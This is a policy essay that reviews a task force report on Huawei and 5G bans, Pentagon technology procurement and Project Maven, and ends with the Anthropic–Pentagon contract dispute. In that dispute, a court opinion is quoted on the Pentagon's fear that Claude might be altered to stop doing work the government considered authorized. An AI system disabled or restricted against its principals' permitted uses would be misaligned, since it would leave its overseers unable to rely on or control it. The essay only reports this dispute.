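Britain's change of mind is the most awkward for the Task Force. In January 2020 the British government did roughly what the forecast implied, barring Huawei from the core and capping its share of the rest of the network at 35 percent. In May Washington tightened the sanctions so that chipmakers anywhere needed a license to use American tools to make Huawei's chips. Britain's cybersecurity agency concluded that it could no longer be confident in equipment built with substitute chips, and in July the government announced the ban. Conservative members of Parliament had also been pressing for one, but the tougher sanctions brought it about within two months, after more than a year of American warnings had failed to.

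Germany has moved more slowly. A 2024 agreement with its operators let Huawei's base stations stay. Semlali's *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the German network regulator was considering whether to class base stations as critical components, which could push Huawei and ZTE out. The Interior Ministry also wanted to keep critical parts from risky suppliers out of 6G. Spain, by contrast, is keeping Huawei in its mobile networks. El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026) reported that the two countries are the most exposed in the EU to Chinese suppliers.

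The EU recommended limits on risky suppliers in 2020 but left the decisions to its members. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules with a 36-month deadline for removing these suppliers' equipment, but national governments wanted a more flexible deadline (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). The Commission also wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, but member states have reportedly dropped that part for fear of Chinese retaliation (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). Regulators could still exclude individual companies.

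Cost is the other obstacle. Seventeen telecom chief executives warned that the rules could cost up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (Huang, 2026) reports that GSMA Intelligence, the industry's research group, gave a similar figure, about three times the Commission's estimate. Operators have an incentive to estimate high, but governments have underestimated such costs before. Congress set aside $1.9 billion in 2020 to replace Chinese equipment, mostly at small rural carriers, and four years later had to provide another $3 billion.

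The forecast was wrong about several of America's closest allies, but it was right about Europe as a whole, which has not completely banned Huawei, and about much of Africa, Asia and the Middle East, where the company still sells widely.

### The case for a full ban

Supporters of a full ban argue that inspection cannot make a hostile supplier safe. A laboratory may approve one version of a base station's software, but the manufacturer will keep sending updates, some of them urgent. Medin and Louie added that suppliers' staff often run and repair the network and have passwords that let them install software or change settings. Chinese law can require companies to assist the intelligence services.

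Restricting Huawei to the edge of the network may not reduce the risk much either. Mike Burgess, then head of Australia's signals intelligence agency, said in 2018 that 5G was erasing the distinction between core and edge, so a threat anywhere in the network was a threat to all of it.

European operators have replied that governments should judge equipment by its security, regardless of origin. In a statement carried by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online in *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026), Anja Tretbar-Bustorf of the Austrian operator Magenta called for clear requirements, effective controls and objective certification. Certification would help with careless programming, a problem that Medin and Louie found among suppliers everywhere. It would do much less to protect against a supplier that is honest when inspected but later receives an order from its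 government.

A better reply is that a ban closes only one route into a network. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several of the largest American carriers, which did not rely on Huawei equipment. A German rail shutdown in June 2026 prompted calls to expel Chinese technology, but WinFuture's *Nach Bahn-Chaos* (2026) attributed the failure to a maintenance error. The danger from Huawei is mostly that it could give China leverage in the future, and governments have to decide how much to pay to avoid that. The case for a ban is strongest in the network core and in new networks, where there is little or no Huawei equipment to remove.

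American forces also use networks in countries that will never ban Huawei, so precautions make sense whatever allies decide. The Task Force therefore advised the military to assume that Chinese-built networks were open to attack and to plan backups. Medin and Louie proposed checking every request for data, even from inside the network, and sending a constant flow of traffic so that an observer could not detect preparations for an operation.

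### Huawei after the sanctions

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted in June 2019 that American measures would reduce the company's revenue by $30 billion over two years. Revenue instead rose to 891 billion yuan in 2020, helped by stockpiled chips. It then fell to 637 billion yuan in 2021, a drop of more than $35 billion, after the tighter rules cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips and the company sold its Honor phone brand. By 2024 revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan.

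The damage was mainly to Huawei's phone business. The research firm Dell'Oro put Huawei's share of the world network equipment market at about 31 percent in 2024. Medin and Louie had cited a different firm's count of 28 percent for 2018. China's huge home market protected Huawei from losses in Europe, which fits the Task Force's account of its advantages.

The warning about self-reliance has held up well. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China by SMIC, using a process about five years behind the leading manufacturer's. Huawei's AI chips have since become a leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The company spent about $25 billion on research in 2024, more than the $15 billion to $20 billion a year it had been planning in 2019. China had wanted its own chip industry since at least 2014, but the sanctions gave Huawei, which had been content to buy American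 components and have its chips made in Taiwan, a pressing reason to help build one.

Medin and Louie had foreseen that export controls could make China self-sufficient sooner, but wanted them anyway because they thought slowing Huawei's expansion would give Western suppliers time. That tradeoff looks poor judging by Huawei's share of the world market for network equipment, but better in Britain, where tighter sanctions led directly to Huawei's removal.

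## Getting commercial technology into the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

Unlike in 5G, where the United States had no maker of radio equipment, American companies lead in software and AI, but the Pentagon is slow to buy from them. Manyika and colleagues warned that rivals can buy many of the same products, so the advantage goes to the military that puts them to use first. China was trying to be first through civil-military fusion.

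### Why the Pentagon buys slowly

The Pentagon paid for almost half of American semiconductor research from the 1950s until the 1970s. Private companies have since taken over much of the research it depends on. In 2015 the four largest American defense contractors together spent only 27 percent as much on R&D as Google did.

The Task Force showed the shift by comparing growth over four decades in the Pentagon's research budget, which it put at "roughly 175 percent," with growth in R&D worldwide, which it put at more than 1,875 percent. The first figure is wrong. The budget rose from $37 billion to $66 billion, or about 78 percent. The mistake probably arose because $66 billion is 178 percent of $37 billion. Correcting it strengthens the Task Force's case, since it means the Pentagon fell behind even faster. But the Pentagon's research budget in the mid-1970s was only about $10 billion in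 the dollars of the time, so the $37 billion must have been adjusted for inflation. The worldwide figure probably wasn't, which would exaggerate the gap.

Most military software projects follow the waterfall method. Officials list everything the software must do, invite bids, choose a contractor and hold the contractor to the list. By the time the software arrives, its users may need something else. The Defense Innovation Board's April 2019 study, *Software Is Never Done*, counted 81 major software programs with budgets totaling $17.9 billion. It concluded that much of the Pentagon's software took too long, cost too much and was too brittle.

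Investors expect most start-ups to earn revenue within 18 months, but the Pentagon can take two years to award a contract, and testing and approval come after that. Many start-ups therefore sell to businesses instead.

The military also had few people who could write software or judge what it was buying. Of the roughly 320,000 people in uniform in the Air Force in 2017, about 400 were enlisted software developers, and there were no officers in that career field.

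Hardware was harder still because it took more money to start a company. A hardware start-up typically needed $5 million to $20 million in its first large funding round, compared with $1 million to $3 million for a software company, yet software attracted 92 percent of American venture capital in 2017. The Task Force gave the example of drones. The American company 3D Robotics relied on contract manufacturers and lost out to DJI of Shenzhen, which built its own products and came to hold 70 percent of the commercial market. Yet the Task Force's defense proposals deal almost entirely with software, contracts and people.

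### A fund for rapid integration

The Task Force wanted each military service and federal agency to spend 0.5 to 1 percent of its budget on rapidly integrating new technology. Each agency head would hire a specialist in a field such as robotics or genomics from outside government to serve as a deputy for two to four years. The deputy would award contracts only to companies that don't normally work for the government, and would aim for an average of 30 days from proposal to contract.

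The Pentagon asked Congress for $718 billion for fiscal 2020, about $602 billion of it for the Army, Navy and Air Force departments. Applied to those totals, the Task Force's percentages produce large sums:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percent of the Pentagon's request | $3.6 billion |
| 1 percent of the Pentagon's request | $7.2 billion |
| 10 percent of the three departments' requests, the proposed limit on moving money | $60 billion |
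| DIU's request for 2020 | $164 million |
| Air Force awards to 51 start-ups at one event | $3.5 million |

Even the smaller version of the fund would have been about 22 times the size of DIU and roughly equal to the budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The Task Force's favorite example of speed was the Air Force event, where officials used a one-page contract, paid by credit card and finished in minutes a process that had taken months. Half the companies had never worked with the government. But the average company received only about $69,000, and it would take about 1,000 such events to spend $3.6 billion.

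The 30-day goal has a similar problem. Its model was Cyber Fast Track, a DARPA program that awarded 130 contracts within 2 to 16 days of the first proposal, at an average of almost $150,000. Spending $3.6 billion in amounts that small would take about 24,000 contracts a year. DIU's first 65 contracts averaged about $3 million, and at that size the Pentagon would need almost 1,200 a year. Larger contracts would reduce the number needed, but officials could hardly check a $50 million purchase as quickly as a $150,000 one. The goal makes sense for trials, but the Task Force did not explain how a successful trial would lead to a large order, and many start-ups fail while waiting for one.

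The proposals contain little designed for the intelligence agencies, although the report warned that they too would fall behind. The agencies would have had to set up the same fund. The national intelligence budget was $62.7 billion in 2020, so their share would have been $314 million to $627 million, part of it already counted in the Pentagon's total. The report also praised In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm, and a Silicon Valley outpost of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. But its defense recommendations do not mention security clearances, without which a start-up may be unable to learn what an intelligence agency needs. Seven years later, DIU planned a contract that would speed up clearances for start-ups (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*).

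### Moving money without Congress

Reprogramming means moving money that Congress has approved from one purpose to another within the same year. The Task Force wanted to let the services reprogram up to 10 percent of their budgets, so that they could pay a promising company without waiting for the next budget. Congress had set the Pentagon's general limit on transfers at about $4 billion for 2020. The proposal would have raised it to around $60 billion, which is more than three times the combined budgets of the 81 software programs and far more than contracts with start-ups could plausibly require.

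Members of Congress already had a reason to refuse the Task Force's proposal. In March 2019 the Pentagon shifted $1 billion toward a wall on the Mexican border over the objection of Adam Smith, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee. In February 2020 it moved another $3.8 billion, much of it from aircraft and other equipment that Congress had chosen to buy. The committee's senior Republican, Mac Thornberry, also objected to that transfer, calling it contrary to Congress's constitutional authority. Smith and Thornberry were not responding to the Task Force, but the transfers show how an administration could use the power it proposed.

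Manyika and colleagues acknowledged that Congress would need new ways to oversee this money, but did not describe any. The one body they proposed, a "venture-oriented advisory board", would have advised the Pentagon on moving faster. At the launch, McRaven was more candid about the difficulty. He called the budget process laborious but said it helped ensure that the Pentagon spent taxpayers' money correctly, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript. He also thought the military should not "fail fast" with aircraft and submarines, because failure there can kill people.

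The DIB's software study proposed a better solution, a single budget category for software. The Pentagon normally has separate accounts for developing, buying and maintaining a product, which makes little sense for software that keeps changing. Congress began a pilot with eight programs in the 2021 budget. Managers could move money between stages of a program's work, but Congress still decided what each program was for.

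### Members with a stake

Several Task Force members stood to gain if the Pentagon bought more from young companies. Nicholas Beim's firm, Venrock, had invested in Percipient.ai, which sells image analysis for national security. Amir Husain ran SparkCognition, an AI company with a Boeing joint venture. Raj Shah, who had led DIU, had co-founded a cybersecurity start-up. The report listed these connections in its members' biographies. Its proposed fund would have excluded traditional contractors, and its advisory board would have given venture investors a formal role.

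Eric Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had invested in AI start-ups while serving on it. Walter Shaub, a former director of the federal government's ethics office, called this a conflict of interest. Schmidt's spokesperson said he had complied with the rules.

The members' interests are a reason to check their proposals, especially the size of the fund, but not to dismiss their account of the problem, because the long delays and outdated systems are real. Established contractors also have an interest in keeping a system that they know how to use and newcomers don't.

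### DIU and the buying rules since 2019

No administration adopted the 0.5 to 1 percent rule, but Congress eventually gave DIU much more money. Its budget rose from $191 million in 2023 to $983 million in 2024. The 2024 budget was about 0.12 percent of the Pentagon's request, less than a quarter of the Task Force's minimum, although other offices also had funds for new technology. In January 2025 the DIB called for a bigger DIU budget and more infrastructure (Albon, 2025, *Trump’s Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*). That July, Congress added $2 billion to expand DIU's work with commercial technology.

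The Task Force asked the Pentagon to keep the Defense Innovation Board (DIB). The Biden administration suspended the board in 2021 and revived it the next year under Michael Bloomberg. The Trump administration dismissed the members of the Pentagon's advisory boards in April 2025 and later merged the DIB with the older Defense Science Board.

DIU has also changed direction. Doug Beck, a Task Force member and former Apple executive, became its director in 2023 and resigned in August 2025 in circumstances that were not immediately clear (Albon, 2025, *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns*). His successor, Owen West, cut DIU's seven technology portfolios to three: drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs", which link sensors to weapons. In October 2026 West left to help set up a new command for autonomous warfare, and Travis Metz, a former venture capital investor, became acting director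 (Vincent, 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*). The new focus addresses the weakness in drones that the Task Force described, but it makes DIU less useful as a route into the Pentagon for companies in other fields.

The Pentagon's buying rules have changed substantially since 2019, in ways that address the problems the task force identified. In December 2019 Congress ordered a separate procedure for buying software, which the Pentagon introduced in 2020. It requires programs to deliver usable software within a year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the default in March 2025. An executive order in April 2025 told the Pentagon to prefer commercial products. In August the Pentagon abolished its joint staff's process for approving requirements for new weapons. In November Hegseth put groups of related programs under single executives with more freedom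 to shift money among them, and Congress included many similar changes in the defense law it passed in December.

These reforms allow officials to move faster. The Task Force thought senior leaders already wanted to take more risks and that resistance came from the "bureaucratic middle", the officials who write and approve contracts. Those officials still have more to fear from a failed purchase than from a slow one, and new rules alone won't change that.

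### Finding engineers and keeping them

The Task Force's largest proposal on talent was a US Digital Service Academy. Like West Point, it would admit students by congressional appointment and charge them nothing, and its graduates would owe the government about five years of service, in uniform or as civilians. The Task Force also proposed a technology version of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains officers at ordinary universities. The report gave no size or cost for either program.

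In March 2021 Schmidt's commission recommended its own version of the academy, intended mainly for civilian officials. Congress never created it. A law passed in December 2022 gave a similar name, the Cyber and Digital Service Academy, to a Pentagon scholarship program at existing universities, which requires a year of service for each year of support. The closest program to a technology ROTC is the Defense Civilian Training Corps, which prepares students for civilian jobs in defense acquisition. It started in 2023 at four universities with about 90 students. Scholarships are cheaper than a new campus and quicker to start, so Congress probably made the better choice, though on a small scale.

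The Task Force also wanted short-term exchanges. It proposed sending more officers to work at companies, bringing graduate students into government during their training, and doubling the US Digital Service, a group of about 185 technologists in the White House.

At the launch, Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, asked from the audience what would happen if Congress funded everything and 25,000 talented technologists arrived at the Pentagon. She thought they "would not have a very good experience", and compared running a unit like DIU to launching an insurgency. She asked how the Pentagon would change careers, procurement and management to receive them.

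The number was too high, since the plan's 25,000 undergraduate scholarships were for science students in general. But the objection was a good one, and McRaven largely accepted it. He said that recruits would arrive gradually, and admitted that even then he was not sure the Pentagon was ready. Reformers had changed personnel and budget rules only at the margins for 50 or 60 years. He called for a complete review led by Congress and the Pentagon, and cited the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, in which Congress reorganized the military despite its leaders' resistance. He was conceding a gap in the report, since Manyika and colleagues had named the lack of a career path for technical specialists as a major obstacle but hadn't proposed one.

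Later events mostly support Flournoy. Nearly all the remaining staff of the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's small team of technologists, resigned in the spring of 2025 after clashing with the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign. The administration had already turned the US Digital Service into the base for that campaign. In December 2025 it announced a Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists serving for around two years, which closely resembles what the Task Force wanted. The same month, the Army took the smaller step of creating a career field for officers who specialize in AI, which gives people with technical skills a reason to stay.

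### Project Maven and the argument over permitted uses

The Task Force also hoped that exchanges would ease the political conflict between the Pentagon and technology workers. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, and hired Google to help. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 saying that the company should not be in the business of war. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It then withdrew from bidding on a $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing project, citing those principles.

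At the launch, McRaven attributed the protest to facial recognition, but the employees' letter objected to helping with warfare in general. He conceded that the Pentagon and the company should have discussed the uses of the technology before they started.

Manyika and colleagues thought that more contact would help. They wanted technology executives to tell employees that working with the Pentagon was the best way to influence how the military uses AI, and they suggested starting with projects that few people would oppose, such as disaster relief. They cited a BuzzFeed survey of 1,000 technology workers, in which 59 percent agreed that their companies should take on military projects. That suggests the protesters were a minority, though skilled engineers can still stop a project when most of their colleagues support it.

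Shah took the idea further in an additional view that two other members joined. He wrote that Stanford and MIT had each produced more than 100 ROTC graduates in 1960 but now produced fewer than a dozen a year, and that the share of Fortune 500 chief executives who were veterans had fallen from 59 percent in 1980 to 6 percent. The ROTC comparison leaves out the draft, which gave students in 1960 a strong reason to join. Shah wanted to reopen military bases in places like Boston and San Francisco, so that engineers would have military families as neighbors, and to expand the reserves for people who did not want to give up a private career. The reserve proposal has been more practical. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives, including the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, as part-time lieutenant colonels.

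Contact between technology companies and the Pentagon can correct misunderstandings but can't settle a real disagreement about what AI should do. Google employees' protest against Project Maven succeeded even though Eric Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board and sat on the board of Google's parent company throughout the dispute.

Google later changed its position without any such program. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and in December its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, a service for the Pentagon's roughly three million personnel. More than 1.1 million people had used the service by February 2026. Maven continued after Google left. By May 2025 it had over 20,000 users, and the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's contract for Maven's main software to about $1.3 billion. By 2024 thousands of analysts at the intelligence agencies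 were using Osiris, a CIA AI tool that summarizes public information.

The dispute has since moved from employees to contracts. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree, but Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented a supply chain risk, and three days later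 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

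The Pentagon argues that the government should decide which lawful missions to carry out, and that it can't depend on software whose maker might disable it. Anthropic replies that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Either side can reasonably walk away from a contract it dislikes, but the designation goes further by barring defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

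This is a difficult case for the Task Force's advice because Anthropic followed it, working directly with the Pentagon and trying to influence how the military used its technology. The two sides met at the highest level and understood each other's terms, but still could not agree. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers, or to stay away, as many start-ups did in 2019 because of the delays.

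Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.
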